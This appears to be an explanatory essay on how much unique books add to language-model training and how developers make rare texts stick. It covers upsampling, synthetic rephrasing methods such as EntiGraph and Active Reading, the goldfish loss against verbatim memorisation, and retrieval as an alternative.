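The score on BoolQ improved by 4.5 per cent with fiction, science and technology books, and by 6 per cent with fiction alone. The gains on SIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, reached 5.5 per cent.

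These gains are much larger than 0.06 per cent, but they don't show that the models benefited from unique facts. The article suggests that only a model trained on Tolkien's books could answer with certainty a BoolQ question about whether elves and humans can mate in *The Lord of the Rings*. But BoolQ in its standard form supplies a Wikipedia paragraph with each question, so it mainly tests reading, and many web pages also discuss Tolkien's elves. If new facts had caused the gains, adding science and technology books should have helped more than adding fiction alone. Fiction alone helped more, which suggests that the models learned more from long passages of good prose, though the 1.5 per cent difference may be chance.

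The result also depends on what the books replaced. Replacing badly written web pages with books would produce a gain even if the books were ordinary. Meta did not publish these experiments. One of its engineers mentions more than a hundred ablations in the development of Llama 4 and earlier models, but AI companies don't publish such results. Vincent suggests that publishing them would help copyright owners who are asking for payment.

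*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) tests the effect of leaving websites out of the training data when their owners have told crawlers to stay away. Models with 1.5 billion parameters trained without these sites learned general knowledge about as well as models trained on everything, but leaving out the major publishers made them worse at biomedicine. General knowledge appears on so many pages that losing some sites hardly matters, while specialist knowledge has fewer substitutes. The test used web pages, but the scientific books that buyers have been seeking from Elsevier and Wiley probably resemble those pages more than novels do.

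### Why a library can matter when a single book does not

The simplest reason is that small gains add up. In the example of Feldman's theory, one stored case added a hundredth of a percentage point, and 452 of them added 4.5 points. A benchmark could detect the combined gain but not the gain from a single case.

Books also overlap in what they teach. If two books explain the same surgical technique and a model needs only one of them to learn it, a test that removes one book at a time will give both a value of zero, even though the model would not learn the technique if both were removed. Unique books do not share facts in this way, but they do share ways of writing and arguing, so a model that loses one book still learns those from the rest.

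Books can also add more together than separately. If a model needs ten statements of a fact before it can recall it, one book that states the fact once adds nothing by itself, but ten such books may add a great deal. The Shapley value, a method from economics, divides a group's value among its members by averaging what each one adds over every possible order of joining. For two interchangeable books on surgery, it gives each book half the value of the technique. But the number of possible orders grows so fast with the number of books that researchers can only estimate the Shapley value, and each step in the estimate may require training another model.

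Much of a model's improvement on a text can also come from training on similar texts. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, nearly two-thirds of the model's improvement on an inserted paper came from the other papers of the same kind.

Even a large collection of unique books may not noticeably raise a model's score on a general benchmark. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million such books are together relevant to one user question in a thousand, and that training on a book raises the chance of a right answer to questions about it by two percentage points. Accuracy over all questions then rises by only 0.002 percentage points. But if users ask a billion questions a day, a million of those concern the books, and the model gives 20,000 more right answers a day. On average, each book accounts for one question a day and one extra right answer every 50 days.

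Costs also favour the library. At Google's reported cost per book, scanning a million books would cost about $16 million, plus the price of the copies. That is modest for a company like Meta, which has invested hundreds of millions of dollars in language models. Licensing the same books would be much harder, because authors usually hold the rights and a developer would have to negotiate with each one. Meta pointed out in its brief that it could have bought used copies instead, which would have paid the authors nothing.

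Developers have paid for access to large collections controlled by a single publisher. Jia and Nagaraj mention a payment of about $23 million to Wiley for one-time use of previously published academic papers. They argue that suppliers of more unique text deserve more bargaining power. Their results support this for a publisher with thousands of specialist titles, but much less for an author with only one.

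### Uniqueness and the other merits of books

A book can be good training data without being unique. Tarkowski and colleagues list merits including length, editing and breadth, none of which depends on whether the same content appears elsewhere in the corpus.

A book's length helps a model connect passages that are far apart. One of Meta's expert witnesses described books as "long but consistent" because they keep to one style and structure for hundreds of pages. Famous novels offer this as much as obscure ones do. The benefit also depends on how developers cut up the text. A training sequence of about 4,000 tokens holds only a few pages of a book, but a sequence of a million tokens can hold the whole book.

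Training on shorter sequences can also teach a model to handle long texts. *Stacked from One* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adapted existing models to handle inputs of more than 128,000 tokens by training them on sequences of about 8,000. The training data left out Books3, which copyright problems had made unavailable. This is weak evidence that books are unnecessary, however, because Meta had already trained one of the starting models, Llama 2, on Books3.

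Edited books give a model examples of clear sentences and well-organised arguments. Famous and obscure books have usually both had an editor, but a privately printed memoir may not have. Books also tend to have better records of author, title and date than web pages do, which helps a developer judge where a claim comes from. They can also add periods, places and languages that are poorly covered on the web. This benefit is more closely tied to a book's uniqueness, but a developer can get much of it free from collections such as Harvard's.

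Of the qualities that make a book valuable, expertise overlaps most with uniqueness. A monograph on battery chemistry is valuable because a specialist wrote it, and its details are so specialized that few other documents repeat them, unless the author has also published them in freely available papers.

Existing measurements don't separate these merits. Meta's experiments compared books with whatever text they replaced, so any of the merits could explain the gains. Jia and Nagaraj's comparison of books by number of reviews comes closer to isolating uniqueness, because popular and obscure books are probably similar in length and editing, but it measured only the recall of names. A cleaner experiment would train two models on equal numbers of books from the same publishers and years, one on titles that other documents often quote and summarise and the other on titles that they hardly mention.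 Researchers would then test both models on general benchmarks and on questions about the books.

The benefits probably also diminish at different rates. After a few hundred thousand well-edited books, another one can't teach a model much more about following a long argument, but it still adds its own facts. For a developer that already has a large library, new content is therefore the main reason to buy more books. It is also what a model learns least effectively from a single reading.

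## How developers make a rare text stick

Developers remove duplicate texts from web data, because uncontrolled repetition can harm a model, and then repeat some texts on purpose. The simplest method is to train on the same text several times. A more elaborate method is to have a model rewrite the text in many forms, so that training repeats the content in different words.

### Upsampling

Developers choose a share of the training run for each source of text, and the share need not match the source's size. Giving a source more than its size would earn is called upsampling. The average number of exposures is

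exposures = tokens in the training run × the source's share ÷ tokens in the source

OpenAI published these figures for GPT-3, which it released in 2020 and trained on 300 billion tokens. The exposures below come from the formula and are approximate because OpenAI rounded the shares.

| Source | Tokens available | Share of training | Average exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 60% | 0.4 |
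| Web pages linked from Reddit | 19 billion | 22% | 3.5 |
| First book collection | 12 billion | 8% | 2.0 |
| Second book collection | 55 billion | 8% | 0.4 |
| English Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 3.0 |

OpenAI did not say which books the two collections contained, but how much a book was used in training depended heavily on which collection it was in. GPT-3 trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, so a 100,000-token book filled about 49 of them. Training went through a book in the first collection about twice, but used only about 21 of the 49 sequences from a book in the second.

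The Pile, an open corpus that the research group EleutherAI released the same year, also repeated some sources more than others. One pass over it included its Common Crawl text once, the pirated books in Books3 one and a half times, the old books in Project Gutenberg two and a half times and English Wikipedia three times.

Training mixtures are harder to find now. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that developers who release only a model's parameters often reveal little about its training text beyond the number of tokens. They do disclose the mixture for their own model, Apertus. The estimate that gave its best web pages about 2.4 exposures gives about 2.9 for the best-rated computer code, which was counted twice in the last stage. A cleaned copy of Wikipedia was added only in the last stage and got about half an exposure, though earlier web text presumably included many of the same articles.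 The training data had no book collection apart from passages planted to test memorisation.

Upsampling a large library takes up a large share of a training run. Suppose a developer has a million books of 100,000 tokens each, or 100 billion tokens, and a training run of 15 trillion. If the books get 2 per cent of the run, each has three exposures. Sixteen exposures, the point at which the larger Hubble model clearly recognised book passages, would take almost 11 per cent of the run. Even that would probably have less effect than it did in the Hubble experiment, whose larger corpus was a thirtieth the size of this run.

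### From one passage to many texts

Upsampling repeats only the author's exact words, while rephrasing supplies the varied wording that helps a model recall facts.

To teach a model the sentence about the mill at Aldercote, a developer uses software to cut the county history into passages that fit into a prompt. The software gives each passage to an existing model with an instruction. The model might be told to write questions and answers, such as "When did Aldercote lose its mill?" with the answer 1803, to summarize the chapter, or to retell it as a letter from the miller's daughter. The developer checks the results, mixes them with ordinary text, and trains on the mixture.

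A model asked to paraphrase the same page a hundred times soon produces nearly the same paraphrase each time. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, avoided this with a method called EntiGraph. A model first lists the important people, places and ideas in a document. It then receives the document again with two or three of these items and writes about how they are related. Four items from the Aldercote passage (the town, the mill, the fair and the year) give six pairs and four triples, enough for ten different texts. Fifty items give 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples.

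Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, asked a model to propose ways of studying a particular document, then had it apply each one separately. For a document about a historical period, it might put the events on a timeline. One version of the prompt asked only for good ways to study the text. The other described the kind of test to come, such as a trivia competition, and had the model imagine the test questions first.

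### What rephrasing does to the answers

Yang and colleagues worked with 265 articles and short books that existing models had learned poorly. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens each and totaled 1.3 million. The researchers used EntiGraph, with GPT-4 as the generator, to expand the collection to 455 million tokens, about 350 for every original one. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the generated text, mixed with ordinary web text, and tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the collection without showing it the documents.

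The model's score rose from 39.5 to 56.2 per cent, where guessing would give 25. GPT-4 scored 51.3 per cent without the documents, so the smaller model can't just have absorbed what GPT-4 already knew. Training on the original 1.3 million tokens left the model worse than no extra training. Rephrasing the documents with three fixed instructions helped much less than the same amount of EntiGraph text, and Yang and colleagues stopped generating rephrased text at 38 million tokens. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) restates the finding that each additional batch of rephrased text quickly becomes less useful.

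It may seem odd that rewriting helps, since it adds no information. Yang and colleagues suggest that it rearranges what the source contains. A book may link the mill to its owner in one chapter and the owner to a lawsuit in another, without ever discussing the mill and the lawsuit together. A generated text about that pair states the connection directly. In their simplified mathematical version, a model knows only the relations that its training text states, and each generated text may add some. The share of relations it knows after t generated texts is roughly

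share known = p + C × (1 − average of (1 − a)^t)

Here p is the share of relations that the source states directly, and C is the further share that a reader could infer from it. The chance that a generated text includes a particular missing relation is a, which varies by relation. Easily inferred relations appear quickly and obscure ones slowly, so the curve climbs fast and then levels off. It can't rise above p + C, because rewriting can't supply relations that the book neither states nor implies. The curve fits the measured scores well, although real models don't store relations in this all-or-nothing way.

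Lin and colleagues compared several kinds of text by further training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on documents that answer two sets of hard questions. One set had 3,449 obscure questions with answers in Wikipedia. The other drew on companies' financial filings, and the column below covers questions from it that mainly ask for a stated fact. Each method of rewriting the documents produced about four billion words.

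| Extra training | Wikipedia questions | Financial questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| The original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Active Reading, general prompt | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| Active Reading, prompt describing the test | 66.3% | 61.5% |
| None, but with the right document in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% |

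Repeating the documents was by far the weakest form of extra training. With Active Reading, the model did as well as a copy without the extra training that was given the right Wikipedia document. The prompt that described the test helped only slightly on one set and hurt on the other, so the gains don't depend on preparing for a known test.

Variety in the training texts seems to explain much of the difference. When Lin and colleagues checked 100 of the Wikipedia questions, the generated questions and answers covered slightly more of the required facts than the Active Reading texts did, yet the model learned less from the questions and answers. The Active Reading texts shared fewer phrases with one another. Using a larger model to write the texts did not help either. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 66 per cent after training on text it had written itself and 62 per cent after training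 on text from a 70-billion-parameter model.

However, these documents differ from unique books because, as Lin and colleagues point out, any mainstream model has been trained on Wikipedia's content several times during pretraining. The extra training may partly have made weakly stored facts easier to recall. The articles that Yang and colleagues used are closer to a unique book, though most are far shorter.

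### A whole encyclopedia at once

A developer with a library needs the method to work on millions of documents. Lin and colleagues found that recall of their target facts fell substantially when they added other Wikipedia articles to the training text, even though that text still made up less than 2 per cent of Wikipedia. The model's wrong answers were often close to correct. When asked who received an engineering award in 2010, one version named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year.

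Lin and colleagues recovered most of the loss by raising the learning rate thirtyfold and mixing in much more ordinary web text. The model then regained its score on the target questions even when the relevant documents made up only 2.5 per cent of the training text. The number of training steps on those documents stayed the same. The researchers don't know why the ordinary text helped. It may restore general abilities that the higher learning rate had damaged, or it may leave the model better able to take in new facts.

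They then rewrote all six million articles into a trillion tokens and made four passes over these and a trillion tokens of ordinary text. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 7.3 to 23.5 per cent, ahead of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at 17.1. Its score on TriviaQA, whose questions are more familiar, rose only from 64.3 to 68.5, so rewriting helped mainly with obscure facts.

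### What rewriting costs and what it loses

English Wikipedia has about four billion tokens, so Lin and colleagues generated about 250 tokens for each original one, close to the 350 that Yang and colleagues generated. At those rates, a 100,000-token book becomes 25 to 35 million tokens. A million books would become 25 to 35 trillion, about as much as DeepSeek-AI's entire training run, and a model would have to write it all first. Ten thousand books would need only 250 to 350 billion. Developers can therefore do this for a selection of books, but hardly for everything they scan.

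A smaller expansion may be a sensible compromise. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of generated text, so the last tenfold increase added about as much accuracy as the one before it but required ten times as much additional text.

The rewriting model can also invent details. Yang and colleagues checked part of the generated text for a few books by hand and found no factual errors, but they expect some with harder material, such as a complex research paper. Occasional random errors matter little because the training data also includes hundreds of correct versions. Systematic errors are more serious. If the scanner misreads 1803 as 1308, every retelling repeats the wrong date, and the model learns it firmly. Other documents would contradict the wrong date for a famous event, but not for an event recorded only in that book.

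Rewriting can also lose facts. EntiGraph builds its texts around the items that the model lists as important, so it may leave out a date in a footnote. The new texts don't preserve the author's prose, so a developer who bought the book partly for its sentences still has to train on the original, and may want to do so more than once.

### Training on a text without storing its wording

The opposite concern is that a model may reproduce a repeated book word for word, which exposes its developer to copyright claims. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, introduced the goldfish loss that Apertus later used, which leaves some tokens out:

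goldfish loss = −(1/M) × the sum, over the M tokens kept, of log P(token | all the tokens before it)

The model still receives the omitted tokens as context for the ones that follow. When prompted to recite the passage, it has to predict each omitted token from general knowledge, and a wrong prediction usually makes its output diverge from the original text.

The skipped positions must be the same in every copy. If they were random, the model could learn from one copy what was skipped in another. The software therefore hashes the tokens just before each position and skips the position if the hash falls below a cut-off. Apertus uses the preceding 50 tokens and skips one position in 50.

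Even so few gaps make recitation unlikely. A model that predicted every trained token of a 500-token passage perfectly would still have to guess the ten omitted ones. At 2.7 bits each, typical of the small Apertus test model, the chance of getting all ten right is about one in a hundred million.

Hans and colleagues first tested a goldfish loss, which skipped a quarter of the tokens, where memorisation was almost certain. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 Wikipedia articles, repeating each one 100 times. The model reproduced 84 of the articles exactly when trained with the ordinary loss and none with the goldfish loss.

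Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) ran a more realistic comparison in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*. They trained models on 83 billion tokens, 2 per cent of them from Project Gutenberg books, with some passages appearing up to 128 times. They then scored how much of a passage's 500-token continuation a model reproduced in the right order, where 1 is a perfect copy and unrelated passages score about 0.18. After 128 exposures, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with the ordinary loss scored above 0.95 on most passages. The model trained with the goldfish loss, which skipped 2 per cent of tokens, stayed below 0.4.

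On the same scale, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus scored 0.178 on passages absent from its training data and 0.188 on those inserted 128 times. These scores are weak evidence that the goldfish loss works, because Apertus's developers spread most of those copies over nine trillion tokens. If memorisation depends on copies relative to the size of the corpus, 128 copies there equal little more than one in the run by Xu and colleagues, too few to cause detectable memorisation even with the ordinary loss. The comparison by Xu and colleagues is better evidence, because no Apertus model of that size was trained without the goldfish loss.

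In Apertus, only 22 of 10,672 planted passages scored 0.7 or more, and all came from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems and the Bible. The web contains many copies of these works with different line breaks. A single extra token changes the hash that determines which tokens the goldfish loss skips, so it skips different tokens in each version and the model can learn the whole text from the versions together. The goldfish loss therefore protects a unique book better than a widely copied classic.

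### Whether the facts survive

Benchmark scores changed little in any of these experiments, but that is weak evidence that the models kept their knowledge. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter models scored 24.5 and 27.0 on MMLU, a four-choice test on which guessing gives 25. Scores this close to chance can't show whether one of the models has lost knowledge.

Tests that try to detect which documents a model trained on give better evidence. Although the models could not recite the repeated training passages, Hans and colleagues found that one such test still identified more than 60 per cent of them, while wrongly flagging one in a thousand other passages. The models had therefore retained a good deal about the repeated passages.

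If "1803" were one token, a goldfish loss that skips one token in 50 would have a 2 per cent chance of leaving it out, and one that skips a quarter of tokens would have a 25 per cent chance. Repeating the sentence wouldn't help, because the loss skips the same token in every copy. Rephrasing it would, because each version puts different words before the date, so the loss skips tokens in different places. A developer can therefore use rewritten versions to repeat the facts and the goldfish loss to keep the model from memorizing the original wording.

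The method also requires somewhat more training text. When Hans and colleagues omitted a quarter of the tokens from the loss, they needed 26.7 billion tokens to match the result of training on 20 billion with the ordinary loss. At the 2 per cent that Apertus omits, the difference is negligible.

### Keeping the book outside the model

A developer can also keep the book outside the model and supply relevant passages when they are needed, a method called retrieval. Software cuts a collection into short passages and represents the meaning of each as a list of numbers. When a question arrives, the software represents it the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers, and adds the best of them to the prompt. The text of a million books takes up about half a terabyte, which fits on one disk.

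When Yang and colleagues gave their original Llama model a retrieval system, it scored 60.4 per cent, against 56.2 for the model trained on the generated text without retrieval. The system found the right article for 99.6 per cent of questions, so most of the remaining mistakes came from reading or reasoning. The trained model scored 62.6 per cent with retrieval. In Lin and colleagues' tests, a 70-billion-parameter model with the right documents in its prompt answered 90.6 per cent of the Wikipedia questions and 92.5 per cent of the financial ones, well above any version of the smaller model trained to remember the documents.

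A separate memory is a compromise between storing a book in a model's main parameters and storing it as text. Pouransari and colleagues built one from blocks of parameters, which they fetched by topic. They sorted 3.2 billion documents into 16 groups, divided each group into 16 more, and repeated the split until they had 65,536 small clusters. Every cluster at every level can have its own block, and for each question the software fetches the blocks for the clusters that match. A main model with 160 million parameters, using another 18 million fetched from a bank of 4.6 billion, performed about as well as an ordinary model more than twice its size.

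A county history would share its smallest block with about 49,000 other documents on average, probably including other local histories, and training on football reports would not overwrite it there. Developers can add blocks after pretraining, or remove one if the owner of the text objects, although removing a block also affects its neighbours. So far the researchers have tested the design only with main models far smaller than commercial ones.

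Retrieval makes training on a book unnecessary when the question makes clear what to look for, a passage or two contains the answer, and the developer has the right to keep and use the text. Most questions about the date of the Aldercote fire meet these conditions. Retrieval also returns the exact wording, and the developer can correct an error by editing a file.

Retrieval works less well when the question doesn't point to the book. Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which open models failed to identify about 60 per cent of rare diseases even with the patient's signs in the prompt. A doctor who doesn't suspect the disease can't search for it by name, and searching for the signs alone may lead to pages about more common illnesses. A model that has learned the medical monograph might connect the signs to the disease. Lin and colleagues make a similar case for questions that combine many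 pieces of knowledge, and add that retrieval makes each answer slower and more expensive.

The choice therefore depends partly on how often people will use a book. If thousands of users a day ask about a drug manual, a developer pays once to train on 30 million rewritten tokens and then saves the cost of putting passages into every prompt. For a county history that someone consults twice a year, keeping half a megabyte of searchable text costs less than training.
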